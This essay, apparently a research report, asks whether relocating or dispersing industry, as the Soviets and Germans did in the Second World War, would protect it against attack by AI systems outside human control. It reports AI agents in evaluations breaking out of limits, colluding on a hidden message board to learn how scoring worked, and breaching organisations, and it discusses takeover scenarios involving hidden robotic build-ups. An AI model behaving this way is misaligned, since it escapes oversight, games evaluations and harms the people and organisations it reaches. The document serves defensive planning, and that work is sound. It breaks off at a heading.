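# Would relocating and dispersing industry work against an attack by AI?

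## What relocation and dispersal did in 1941–45, and what an AI attack would mean

Relocation means dismantling a plant and rebuilding it somewhere safer, and dispersal means splitting the production of one large site among many smaller ones. In the Second World War, governments did both on a huge scale to keep industry going when an enemy could reach it. In 1941 the Soviet Union relocated much of its arms industry out of the German army's path, and between 1943 and 1945 Germany dispersed its aircraft industry under Allied bombing. Whether either measure would protect industry from an AI system that people no longer controlled is a newer, hypothetical question.

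Another option, usually called hardening, is to leave the plant where it is and protect it with shelters, barriers, spare parts or controls cut off from outside networks.

The right measure depends on the threat. An army that captures a plant gets the buildings, the stocks and any machines left inside. Hardening the plant with thick walls does not prevent this, nor does dispersing the work among sites that all lie in the army's path, so relocation is the only real defence against capture. Bombers destroy what their crews can find and hit. Dispersal reduces the loss from each hit, hardening limits the damage, and relocation helps if the new site is out of range. Hardening could work very well against bombs. Allied bombs did not get through the 12-foot concrete roofs of the German submarine pens, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), a reprint of the 1945 findings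 of an American inquiry into the air war.

### The Soviet and German cases

When Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, many of the specialised Soviet arms factories stood in the exposed south and west of the country, because it had always been cheaper to expand production where it already existed. On the second day of the war, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. On the third day, he ordered the country's main rolling mill for tank armour moved out of Mariupol and set up a committee to organise the evacuation of industry as a whole.

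The economic historian Mark Harrison gives outline figures for the Soviet evacuation in *Industry and the Economy* (2009). The first wave lasted until the end of 1941 and moved more than 1,500 enterprises. A smaller one followed in 1942, when the German army advanced on Stalingrad. Nearly half of the factories went to the Urals, and most of the others went to central Asia, Kazakhstan, western Siberia and the Volga region. The whole evacuation filled about a million railway wagons and, on Harrison's rough estimate, may have involved up to one eighth of Soviet industrial assets.

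These numbers are less certain than they look. Edwards, in *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, gives 1,523 large defence enterprises, but for 1941 and 1942 together, so the two historians may not be counting the same thing. Local archives also show more moves than historians expected. *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, a policy brief from the Stockholm School of Economics, reports 329 whole or partial enterprises restarted in the southern Urals alone, well above earlier counts. And "up to one eighth" means at least seven eighths of Soviet industry did not move. Some of it was already safe in the east. The Germans captured much of the rest, or the Soviets destroyed it first on Stalin's orders.

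Even so, Harrison concludes that the evacuation made Soviet military survival possible. But his earlier essay in *Barbarossa* (Harrison 1992) describes a war economy "shifted bodily" hundreds of kilometres east, into regions that lacked the workers, housing, food, power and transport links to receive it. Some plants were producing again within weeks, while others were still idle at the end of 1942. He also calls the evacuation an improvisation, though historians disagree about how much planning preceded it.

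In June 1943 the Allies moved the German aircraft industry to the top of their list of bombing targets, and the Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* ranks the dispersal of plants among the most important effects of the bombing. Dispersed production needed a constant flow of parts, and a passage quoted on the blog *allied bombing and german aircraft* (2015) describes shortages at final assembly points after the transport system failed.

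In both countries the defenders benefited from the attacker's limitations. The German army never reached the Urals, and over the whole war most of the bombs that the Allies aimed at precision targets landed more than 1,000 feet from the aiming point. An AI attacker might have neither weakness, or it might have worse ones, depending on the kind of attack.

### What would count as an AI attack

From here on, an "AI attack on industry" means an attack in which one or more AI systems outside human control disable, destroy or seize plants. The systems could act through software, weapons they had seized or built, or people working for them.

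The phrase "outside human control" has a fairly settled meaning in policy work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a review of the research on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more such systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses similar wording, "no clear path to regaining control". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) has a broader definition, which covers any case in which a model departs from its authorised limits so far that its operator can no longer prevent or contain the unwanted results. A single runaway system in one company could meet that definition, so the Safety Report's narrower one better fits a threat to a whole country's industry.

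It also leaves out most of what people now call AI attacks. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* covers a 30 November 2026 alert from the US government's cyber defence agency, which had responded to numerous incidents in which human attackers used AI agents against public bodies and critical infrastructure. According to the agency, the AI agents increased the speed and scale of the attacks, but the techniques and the weaknesses exploited stayed the same.

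Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where an AI system works to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, where, for instance, many systems interact too fast for anyone to step in. Only the adversarial kind resembles a wartime enemy, because the system could adapt to the defence. An accident of this kind could also stop factories, but nothing would be searching for a plant that had moved, and breaking the links between the systems should end it.

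No such attack on industry has happened. Experts disagree widely on how likely any loss of control is, let alone one that leads to an attack on industry. The Safety Report traces the disagreement to differing views on what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. Some experts think that the necessary capabilities will never arrive, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think human extinction is plausible. In February 2026 the report judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control.

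In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded how well each of 19 experimental studies supported the presence of a dangerous property, such as strategic deception or self-preservation. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Many of the experiments took place in artificial settings, and none scored high on whether its results would carry over to the real world. The two available studies of autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself to new machines, had conflicting results. The assessment covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. The Singapore document, from August 2026, already lists agents with high levels of cyber autonomy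 among the new findings.

If people lost control of an AI system, it would still need a way to affect physical plant before it could take over or damage a steelworks. The evidence on whether it could do this is very uneven.

Software is the best documented route. Companies have begun to connect AI to industrial control systems, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment in plants and networks. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for industrial automation or process control. In 26% of operational deployments, the AI could write data or commands back to the control systems. In another 26%, respondents did not know whether it could. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις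 AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes laboratory tests by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton in which AI models broke into industrial controls and moved equipment within minutes, with people approving each risky step.

None of this amounts to an AI system attacking a plant by itself. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the security company Frenos found the best commercial models drafted workable attack plans against water and power systems about nine times in ten. These were simulations using information the testers supplied, and the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos stressed that it had not shown that the models could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. In January 2026, real attackers using Anthropic's Claude against a Mexican water utility failed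 to reach the utility's operational controls.

The evidence on human helpers is thinner. One in five respondents in the SANS survey had encountered deepfakes used to deceive site staff, and plants often approve changes by phone or radio once somebody recognises the caller's voice. An AI system could in principle exploit this habit, or pay people to help. The use of weapons that an AI system has seized or built is conjecture.

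### Three test cases

How well relocation and dispersal would work depends heavily on how an attack arrives, so we use three scenarios as test cases.

An advancing force takes territory step by step, as the German army did in 1941. An AI attack of this kind would need soldiers or machines that could hold ground, and supplies to keep them moving, so this case is the furthest from anything AI systems have done. It is still worth considering because it is the only case in which relocation has a record of success.

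In a long-range strike, missiles or drones hit chosen sites across a country within hours. The nearest parallel is the bombing of Germany, but that campaign lasted years and many of the bombs missed their targets. To launch such a strike, AI systems would have to get hold of the weapons or get people to fire them.

Simultaneous sabotage has no counterpart in the 1940s. The attacker uses access gained beforehand to disable many sites at once through their software, so nothing has to cross a border on the day. The evidence on control systems applies to this kind of attack. Differences between sites used to make it harder. In HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*, the chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos recalls that until about 2021 a substation in Washington and one in Tokyo had different equipment and communication methods, so attackers had to build each destructive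 attack separately. Sites that run the same software lose that protection, however far apart they are.

A real attack could combine these cases. For example, the attacker could sabotage the railways during an advance, which would disrupt the relocation of factories by train.

### Two tests for moving a plant

Relocation works against any attacker only if the plant moves before the attack reaches it and the country can manage without its output until production resumes. Both conditions can be written as simple algebra.

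Let *W* be the warning time, which runs from learning that a plant is threatened to the attack reaching it. Let *D* be the time needed to dismantle the plant and load it. The plant escapes only if

*W* ≥ *D*

Now let *T* be the time in transport and *R* the time to rebuild and restart. The plant makes nothing during any of these stages, so its time out of production is *D* + *T* + *R*. Let *C* be the length of time for which stocks and the output of other plants can cover the gap. The move is useful only if

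*D* + *T* + *R* ≤ *C*

A hypothetical plant might need three weeks to dismantle and load, two weeks on the railway and ten weeks to restart. Moving it makes sense only if it has at least three weeks' warning and its customers can do without its output for fifteen weeks. Customers with eight weeks of stock and no other supplier would run out seven weeks before the plant restarted.

Both tests are minimum conditions. If officials take a week to decide, they use up a week of *W*. A plant that passes the first test can still be attacked on the way, and one that passes both can end up somewhere the attacker can reach. But a plant doesn't have to move whole. In 1941 Soviet crews sometimes took only the most important equipment, which shortens *D* but means the rest has to be replaced at the new site.

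*C* is the least exact of the quantities because it depends on how much shortage a country can stand. Germany's *C* was large for most of the war. The Survey found plenty of idle or partly used machinery that could replace what the bombs destroyed. The Soviet Union's *C* was very small. Its factories delivered more than 2,200 aircraft a month in the third quarter of 1941 and barely more than 1,000 in the fourth, and Harrison attributes the drop to the large share of plants that were in transit. He considers that winter the worst moment of the war, measured by the gap between what the army needed and what it got.

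The two tests also conflict. A manager who starts early is more likely to get the plant out, but gives up production that might have continued for weeks, and gains nothing if the attack goes elsewhere. Waiting preserves that output but risks the whole plant. Soviet managers made both mistakes in 1941 even though they could follow the front on a map, which managers facing an AI attack might not be able to do.

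## How much warning there would be

By 1941 the Soviet leadership had expected a war for years, yet it had no plan to evacuate industry. Its war plans covered only the defence of the frontier. Harrison traces this to the purges of 1937–38, when Stalin's regime executed or imprisoned officers who argued that the army would have to retreat. After that it was treasonous to suggest that an invader might get deep into the country, so nobody prepared the factories for it. Harrison quotes the aircraft minister, who recalled that he and his colleagues knew war was inevitable, but each had put it off in his own mind "to some future moment of his own choosing".

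The evacuation was less prompt than Stalin's early orders make it look. His order about the Kirov works, on the second day of the war, was only for a study. His order about the Mariupol armour mill is dated to the third day, but that date is in doubt. In *Эвакуация предприятий советской танковой промышленности в 1941 г*, which draws on archive documents, the Russian historian Ермолов (2010) puts the decision to move Mariupol's great rolling mill in July. That was still well before the Germans reached the city in October. Orders to move whole plants took much longer to come.

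### The front and the factories in 1941

The last column of the table is the number of days from the order to move a site's main production until the Germans captured the site or cut off its last trains.

| Site | Order to move | Way out closed | Days from invasion to closure | Days from order to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirov tank works, Leningrad | 26 August | 29 August | 68 | 3 |
| Ilyich steelworks, Mariupol | 12 September | 8 October | 108 | 26 |
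| Tank plants, Kharkiv | 12 September | 25 October | 125 | 43 |
| Zaporizhstal steelworks, Zaporizhzhia | 18 August | 3 October | 103 | 46 |

All four sites had at least two months between the invasion and the arrival of the German army. Most of that time had passed before the leadership gave the order.

The Kirov works is the worst case. In the first ten days of July, German tanks were near Pskov, on the distant approaches to Leningrad. On 5 July the State Defence Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, ordered the plant's diesel engine workshop to the Urals, and by 23 July all 16 trains had left with the machines, the workers and their families. Ermolov considers this the best-run move in the tank industry, because the managers had time and relative calm. On 11 July the committee told the rest of the plant to prepare to move, but then postponed the start indefinitely. When it finally ordered the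 tank shops to leave on 26 August, German guns were already shelling the factory. The move was due to finish on 5 October, but the last railway line stayed open for only three days. After that, equipment had to cross Lake Ladoga, and some of it stayed in the city until the siege ended.

In Ukraine the front moved more slowly at first, and the generals hoped to hold it at the river Dnieper. The order to move the plants in Kharkiv and Mariupol came on 12 September, two days after German tanks had broken through behind Kyiv. Each plant was to move in two halves, with the second half working until the first was producing at its new site, so that the army never went without tanks. The first half of the Mariupol works had until 10 October to leave. The Germans occupied the city on 8 October, according to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority.

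On 4 October the committee dropped the two-stage plan and ordered everything out at once. The minister's order of 7 October gave the plants nine days, but the Germans reached Mariupol the next day. The works there still saved two complete rolling mills and a 2,300-tonne press, because its managers had given priority from the start to the equipment that was hardest to replace.

Accounts differ on when Zaporizhstal was dismantled. According to the company's *History* page, work stopped on 18 August and the dismantling finished in October. Чумаченко (2025), in *Розвиток важкої промисловості Запорізького регіону (1941–1942 рр.)*, dates the dismantling of the main equipment to 25 September–3 October. Мороко and Мороко (2012), in *Оборона Запорізького Придніпров’я*, compared the surviving factory reports and found that crews began dismantling an unfinished blast furnace after 30 July, and that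 regular dismantling of the main plants ran from 21 August until the Germans cut it short on 3 October.

The earlier dates are more believable. Мороко and Мороко cite railway figures showing that 12,435 wagons had left Zaporizhstal by 24 September, and another source gives 12,600 for the whole evacuation, apparently in the same units. If both are right, almost everything had gone before 25 September. The two historians warn that wagon counts from this evacuation are unreliable, but the article with the later dates also misdates the destruction of the city's dam, placing it in January 1941, five months before the invasion.

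Zaporizhzhia had almost no short-term warning. On the morning of 18 August, army intelligence expected the Germans to cross the Dnieper further upstream. Within hours the Germans had taken the part of the city on the right bank. The committee ordered the left-bank plants to evacuate the same day, but the destruction of the dam had cut the power, so the cranes stood idle until 21 August. Many managers and workers had also fled. The steelworks had 46 days to evacuate because the Germans then stopped at the river. On 3 October the plants had an hour to send off their last trains, and the Germans intercepted the final ones 20 to 25 km from the city. The Germans occupied the city the next day, according to the local account *45 діб героїчної оборони*.

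### Moving too early or too late

Leaving early costs output, and leaving late can cost the plant. Leningrad is the clearest case of leaving late, and Moscow of leaving early.

On 9 October, a week after the German offensive against Moscow began, the committee decided to move the region's tank plants. The next day it forbade them to remove any machine used for the T-60 light tank without permission, and demanded 30 to 35 tanks a day by 25 October. On 19 October it reversed itself again and ordered the plants to leave immediately. The Germans never took Moscow, so the plants there would probably have survived where they were. The main group promised to resume building tanks on 25 November, but did not finish the first one until 15 December.

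That does not make the decision a mistake, because nobody knew in October that Moscow would hold. A simple rule gives some idea of how sure a planner needs to be. Let *M* be the weeks of output that a plant loses by moving, *L* the weeks of output lost if the attacker takes or destroys it, and *p* the probability that this happens if it stays. Moving costs *M* whatever the attacker does. Staying costs *p* × *L* on average. So moving is better when

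*p* > *M* / *L*

The hypothetical plant in the previous section loses 15 weeks of output by moving. If replacing it from scratch would take two years, or 104 weeks, it should move once the risk passes about 14%. At that level of risk, about six out of seven such moves would turn out to be unnecessary. A government that followed this rule would look foolish most of the time, which makes the rule hard to follow.

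The rule is also too simple. It treats each plant separately, but if every plant with a 14% risk moves at once, the country may run out of the things they make. It also assumes a single decision, when a planner can wait and watch. Ideally, a plant keeps producing until the remaining warning time is only just longer than the time needed to dismantle it. That requires a good estimate of the attacker's speed, and in Leningrad the committee missed that point by weeks.

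Managers who acted too early could be punished. When the Germans reached the Dnieper, the director of the Zaporizhzhia ferroalloy plant had the transformer chambers of his furnaces set on fire, apparently expecting the Germans within hours, but they took another six weeks to arrive. A military tribunal sentenced him to be shot, then sent him to a penal unit instead. A case like that would teach other managers to wait for orders.

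### Long-term and short-term warning

Long-term warning consists of signs that somebody is preparing an attack, while short-term warning begins when the attack is under way. The Soviet Union had years of long-term warning. But long-term warning rarely shows which plants are in danger, so it is more useful for deciding where to build than what to dismantle.

A plant's short-term warning of an advancing force is roughly its distance from the front divided by the speed of the advance. If the front moves 10 km a day, a plant 500 km behind it has 50 days. In 1941 the four sites in the table had 68 to 125 days from the invasion, while a plant on the border might have had hours. The same calculation would presumably apply to an AI force, though such a force might move faster than the German army. The long-term warning could be months to years if the attacker had to build its force first.

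A long-range strike gives far less warning. A drone flying at 180 km/h needs about five and a half hours to cover 1,000 km, a cruise missile at 800 km/h needs an hour and a quarter, and a ballistic missile takes minutes. That is enough time to get people into shelters and perhaps to shut down machinery safely, but not to relocate a plant. Long-term warning might be months if the attacker had to build its weapons, but close to nothing if it took over existing ones.

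There would be more warning if the strikes went on for months, because a plant that survived the first round would have warning of the next. This is how German industry had time to disperse. An attacker able to hit all its chosen targets on the first day would not leave that time.

### Software attacks and the delays of 2026

In simultaneous sabotage, the defenders have warning only if they find the intruder before the plants stop. If the attacker waits *A* days after getting in, and the defenders take *X* days to notice, the warning time is

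*W* = *A* − *X*

A negative result means the plant stops before anybody knows it is in danger. Nobody knows *A*, but several incidents in 2026 give some idea of *X*.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.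 About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

The public heard about the break-in five days after it started, and OpenAI took nine days to trace it to the agents. The second delay may matter more to a planner, because OpenAI had no reason to stop the agents until it made that connection.

Other cases took much longer to come out. On 10 September OpenAI reported an incident from twelve weeks earlier, on 18 June, involving access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. The company itself had learned of it only in August, at least six weeks after it happened. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, at least three months earlier, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached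 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

A later case became public faster. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and had published a report by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

Suppose an attacker waited 30 days between getting into a plant's controls and disabling them. If the defenders needed five to nine days to notice, as in the Hugging Face case, they would have at least three weeks' warning. In theory they could just about dismantle and load the plant in that time, though removing the intruder would make more sense. If they needed six weeks to notice, as in the Medicare case, the plant would have been down for almost two weeks before anyone found out why.

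These delays are only a rough guide, since none of the incidents involved a factory. Some may be too long, because a company can know about an incident well before it tells the public. But there are stronger reasons to think they are too short, and five days looks optimistic for a determined attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic could check their own agents' records, whereas a system outside human control might have no owner checking its records and might hide evidence of what it did. The sample also includes only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

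### Would a build-up give the attack away?

There is a good argument that an AI attack on a whole country's industry would come with plenty of warning. An AI system runs on electricity and chips that human industry supplies. To hold territory, or to survive the collapse of the economy it depends on, it would need robots, power stations and factories of its own. These take a long time to build, and people would notice.

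*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* predicts that people would see any conventional robotic infrastructure and attack it before it was complete. Until then, the AI would rely on a few data centres that its opponents could bomb or cut off from power. The infrastructure would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, which might take around a year, with chip factories the main difficulty. That figure is a guess with no calculation behind it, and the build-up could take much longer. Even one year is almost three times the 125 days that Kharkiv had in 1941.

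The argument works well for an advancing force, which needs large numbers of machines or soldiers. It is weaker for long-range strikes and software sabotage, because destroying factories is much easier than replacing them. A long-range strike could use missiles that a government already owns. The essay's author doubts that an AI system could seize nuclear weapons directly, since the people in charge of them are very cautious, but thinks it would get them if it took over the government. Software sabotage needs no robots or weapons. An AI system that still needed the power grid would have a reason not to attack it, but could attack other industries without cutting off its own power.

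A build-up could also be hidden. In the essay's scenario, the AI system takes over one country through human front men, builds underground and sabotages foreign efforts to investigate. The author admits that hiding something so large would be difficult. Building openly might be easier. In a country where companies were already building robot factories and data centres as fast as they could, satellites would photograph every new site without showing what it was for. This is speculation, but it suggests that other countries could see the build-up and still get no warning from it.

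Warning signs also help only if the government believes them, and Stalin's government was bad at this. According to Harrison, Stalin massed troops on the frontier to deter Germany. The display did not impress the Germans, but it made Stalin more complacent. Once the war began, he ordered the execution of civilian "defeatists", some of whom had only told the truth about military setbacks. Other officials reported good news instead. On 21 September one of them said that all the plants in Zaporizhzhia had been evacuated, although the Zaporizhstal plant was still loading. Two days later the railway stopped supplying wagons for the evacuation, and did not resume until 27 September, six days before the last trains left.

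Honest reporting would only partly solve the problem. Early signs of an AI build-up would probably have innocent explanations, so a government might put the risk at 10 or 20% and wait for proof, even though 20% is enough to start moving under the rule for the hypothetical plant. In 1941 the committee ordered the Kharkiv plants out only after German tanks were behind Kyiv.

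## Which plants can be moved

In 1941 a late evacuation order did far more harm to some Soviet plants than to others. The engine workshop of the Kirov works could be moved with all its machines, while the steelworks in Mariupol had to abandon its furnaces.

The engine workshop was mostly a collection of machine tools, self-contained machines such as lathes and presses that cut or shape metal. A crew can unbolt a lathe, winch it onto a wagon and bolt it down somewhere else. If one is lost on the way, the others still work. Most machine tools are light enough for an ordinary crane and wagon, stand on ordinary concrete and run on ordinary amounts of electricity, so almost any large shed near a power line will do. Crews installed some evacuated equipment in the open air before the factory had walls, as a photograph in the policy brief from the Stockholm School of Economics shows. The workers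 have to move too, because much of the work depends on their skill.

A steelworks is a process plant, built as one connected installation. Bricklayers line a blast furnace by hand inside its shell, and it then burns day and night for years, because letting it go cold can ruin the lining. The furnace also depends on coke ovens, blowers, and water and gas mains, all sized to fit each other. Workers can move the parts that resemble a machine shop, but they can remove the rest only as scrap or after a very long and careful dismantling.

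Most plants have some equipment that can be moved and some that can't, so it is more useful to ask how long the part left behind would take to replace than whether the plant can move. A factory that saves nine tenths of its equipment can still be unusable for three years if the rest takes that long to buy.

### What the Soviet Union could not take

Between the first and second halves of 1941, according to Harrison, Soviet supplies of coal and electricity fell by a third, and supplies of pig iron, crude steel and rolled steel fell by as much as half. Over the same period, tank production rose from 300 to 800 a month, and production of guns and mortars tripled to 12,000 a month. The Soviets could move machines from arms factories east, and many civilian factories had machines that could make weapons, but they could not move mines and furnaces or convert other plants to replace them.

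It is harder to say how much of the fall came from lost territory. Harrison attributes the state of the civilian economy "partly" to what the Germans had captured, but also blames the government for pursuing arms production regardless of the consequences, which took resources from everything else. For coal, lost territory was very probably the main cause, because coal seams cannot be moved. Power stations could be moved only in part. Crews could remove turbines and generators, but not a dam or a boiler house, and the Stockholm brief counts energy plants among the most complicated to evacuate.

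Machine tool output also fell, by two fifths, even though the factories making them should have been among the easiest to move. Some factories were probably in transit, and others had switched to making weapons.

By winter the shortages of metal, fuel and electricity had reached the arms factories, and Harrison thinks war production could have stopped at any moment. In December the aero-engine plants met 24% of their target. In the first ten days of January 1942, shell production was at 20 to 30% of plan. Production fell short partly because some factories were still in transit, and partly because those that had arrived lacked supplies such as steel.

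Successful relocations of heavy industry usually attached the movable part of a plant to an immovable part that already existed at the destination. The Kirov equipment went to a tractor factory in Chelyabinsk. Equipment from Zaporizhzhia went to Magnitogorsk, a city in the Urals that had its own blast furnaces from the 1930s and could supply the steel a rolling mill needs.

### Chip factories

A fab, a factory that makes semiconductor chips, is hard to move because the building is part of the production process. Fans constantly push filtered air through the clean room, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The machines are separate units, several hundred in an ordinary fab and more than a thousand in the largest, but they stand on a thick concrete floor isolated from the rest of the structure so that pumps and passing lorries do not shake them.

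The hardest machine to move is probably the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanner, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Inside it, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin twice each. The first pulse flattens the droplet and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off ultraviolet light, which mirrors carry to the silicon wafer. The scanner can print features 13 nanometres wide and has to align them to within little more than one nanometre. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines.

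In March 2022, a chipmaking scanner from Intel's development fab in Oregon arrived at the company's new fab in Leixlip, Ireland. Engineers Ireland reports that four Boeing 747 cargo planes carried it in pieces of up to 15 tonnes, and more than 35 trucks took it the rest of the way. The scanner has about 700 connections for electricity, chemicals, gases and mechanical services. It takes up four levels of the building, from the basement to a ceiling crane, and Intel had to make the ceiling 10 feet higher than usual to fit the crane. Designing and building the space took 18 months, and more than 100 ASML employees then helped assemble the machine.

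Transport was the easy part of this move, since pieces of 15 tonnes can go almost anywhere with an airport and a decent road. The 18 months of building work would be the obstacle to moving a fab quickly, and a government could avoid most of that delay only by having a suitable empty building ready.

Other shipments were of a similar size. According to Intel's *EUV*, delivering a scanner to the Oregon fab takes three 747s, 40 freight containers and 20 trucks, and the machine weighs nearly 200 tons. An ASML logistics manager interviewed by DHL gives the same numbers of planes and trucks, and adds that shocks or extreme temperatures in transit could damage the components. ASML's newer High-NA scanner, which prints finer patterns, travels in 250 crates. It stands three storeys tall, and AnandTech's *ASML's First High-NA EUV Litho Scanner Arrives At Intel* describes the taller extension Intel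 had to build for it. ASML gives the newer scanner's weight as 150 tonnes, less than Intel's figure for the older, smaller model, but the two companies may not be weighing the same things.

Installing the first High-NA scanner took 250 engineers and six months, according to an ASML spokesperson in Data Center Knowledge's *ASML Shows Off $380M, 165-Ton Machine Behind AI Shift*. Even then it was not ready for production. heise online's *High-NA chips* reports that it still had to be calibrated and was not expected to run at full speed until the next year.

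The six-month figure is for the first machine of its kind, and later ones should take less time to install. AleksandarK reports in *Intel Completes Second ASML High-NA EUV Machine Installation* that ASML claims it now saves time by assembling the scanner at the customer's site, instead of building it at its own factory, taking it apart and rebuilding it. This would help a relocating fab less, because it has to take apart a scanner it already owns.

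Once all the machines are running, engineers have to requalify the line, which means proving that it makes good chips again. They send test wafers through, measure the results, adjust the machines and repeat until enough of the chips work. An advanced wafer typically spends around three months in the line, so two complete rounds take about half a year. Engineers can save time by testing parts of the process separately, but the final check needs finished wafers.

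Relocating a fab's own workers would not bring all the skill it needs, because some of it belongs to suppliers. Intel sent engineers from Oregon to train its Irish team and still needed ASML's staff. ASML stores spare parts close to customers' machines and meets more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, according to its *Customer support*. A fab that moved to a remote region would lose this service, at least at first. Moving ten EUV scanners would take 30 to 40 cargo flights, and setting up all ten at once, at the Irish rate, would occupy more than 1,000 ASML employees. Buying replacements would be no quicker for the newest model, the High-NA scanner, because ASML had completed only six by July 2025, according to *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025).

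Still, companies do buy used fab equipment and reinstall it elsewhere. In 2009 Texas Instruments bought machines from the bankrupt memory-chip maker Qimonda and successfully installed them in a fab building in Richardson, Texas, that had stood empty for several years. But Texas Instruments already had the building and was not under attack. Fabs that make simpler chips, for cars or many weapons, would be better candidates for relocation than fabs that make the latest AI chips, because their machines are smaller and less sensitive.

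An advancing AI force might want to capture a fab intact, since AI systems run on chips. The defenders could prevent this without moving the fab, by removing or wrecking a few essential parts of the lithography scanners. This would follow the Soviet policy of destroying what could not be moved. It would deny the fab's chips to the defenders as well as the attacker.

### Power stations

In 2024–25 Lithuania sent much of the useful equipment from a disused power station in Vilnius to Ukraine, where Russian attacks had badly damaged the grid. The European Commission's *Commission delivers thermal power plant to supply power for 1 million Ukrainians* describes this as the relocation of a full thermal power plant and the Commission's largest logistical operation to date. The move took 11 months and 149 shipments, 40 of them oversized, and the equipment weighed 2,399 tonnes in total. The heaviest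 pieces, transformers and stators (the fixed outer parts of generators), weighed about 172 tonnes each, and Poland's strategic reserves agency helped transport them.

*Ignitis Gamyba Allocates €1.1 Million in Humanitarian Aid for Ukraine's Critical Infrastructure* (2025), from Lithuania's Ministry of Energy, gives slightly different totals of 145 lorries and 2,681 tonnes between September 2024 and October 2025. On either count, "full" is an exaggeration. The station could produce nearly 1,000 MW of heat and electricity combined, and its boilers, chimneys and buildings would weigh many times 2,700 tonnes. Ukraine also doesn't seem to have put the station back together. According to the Commission, the equipment was crucial to emergency repairs in several parts of the country, so it served at least partly as spare parts. The ministry keeps the exact destinations secret, so outsiders cannot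 check how much of the equipment is running.

Delivering the station's parts took about a year, even though conditions were close to a best case. The station had been idle since 2015, so moving it did not reduce the electricity supply. Its owner had kept the equipment in working order, and the roads out of Vilnius were not under attack.

A working gas-fired power station would be hard to move. Its turbines and generators are built in factories and can in principle be transported again, but the largest gas turbines weigh more than 400 tonnes and sit on foundations made for them. The new site would also need a gas pipeline, cooling and a strong connection to the grid. Buying new turbines instead would be slow, because by 2025 manufacturers already had several years of orders to fill.

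A conventional nuclear power station cannot move. The reactor sits in a thick concrete building, the parts around the core are radioactive, and the used fuel needs cooling for years after the reactor shuts down. Building a replacement usually takes well over five years. Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov* is an unusual exception because its designers put its two small reactors on a barge, which tugs towed to the Arctic port of Pevek in 2019.

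### Large power transformers

A large power station needs large power transformers wherever it is built. These units change the voltage on the high-voltage grid, and the biggest weigh about 400 tons, according to the US Department of Energy presentation *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026). To move one, a crew normally drains the oil, lifts the unit onto a special trailer or railway wagon, and takes it along a route where engineers have checked every bridge.

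A large transformer may not fit the substation it is moved to. Manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers of each design on average, so a unit from one substation may have the wrong voltage or connections for another. The Vilnius transformers show that reuse is possible, but Ukraine and Lithuania had months to match the equipment to the damage.

Replacement is even slower. In the second quarter of 2025, waits averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a power station's output, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). In January 2026 the head of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, said some waits were still as long as 40 months, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). A few months later pv magazine (2026) reported waits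 of up to four years for high-capacity units. These longer figures are upper limits, so they do not necessarily conflict with the averages.

One urgent order would probably take less time than these waits suggest. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that typical lead times for transformers rose from about six months to more than two years within four years. Factories can't have become four times slower at building them, so much of the wait must be time spent in the queue. A government could move its most important order to the front and get that transformer much sooner.

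The United States could not replace dozens of large transformers at once. A Johns Hopkins University study, covered in Tuddenham's article, projects that the country will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years if electricity demand stays high, and about 25% short if trade in the raw materials also breaks down. If demand grows modestly, the study projects that supply will hold. Power Magazine cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate of a 30% shortage of power transformers in 2025 alone, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. All of these estimates also assume peacetime. An attacker that destroyed 50 large transformers would add 50 custom orders to the queue, and only one American mill makes the special steel for their cores. This is a good reason to protect transformers where they are.

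### Refineries and chemical works

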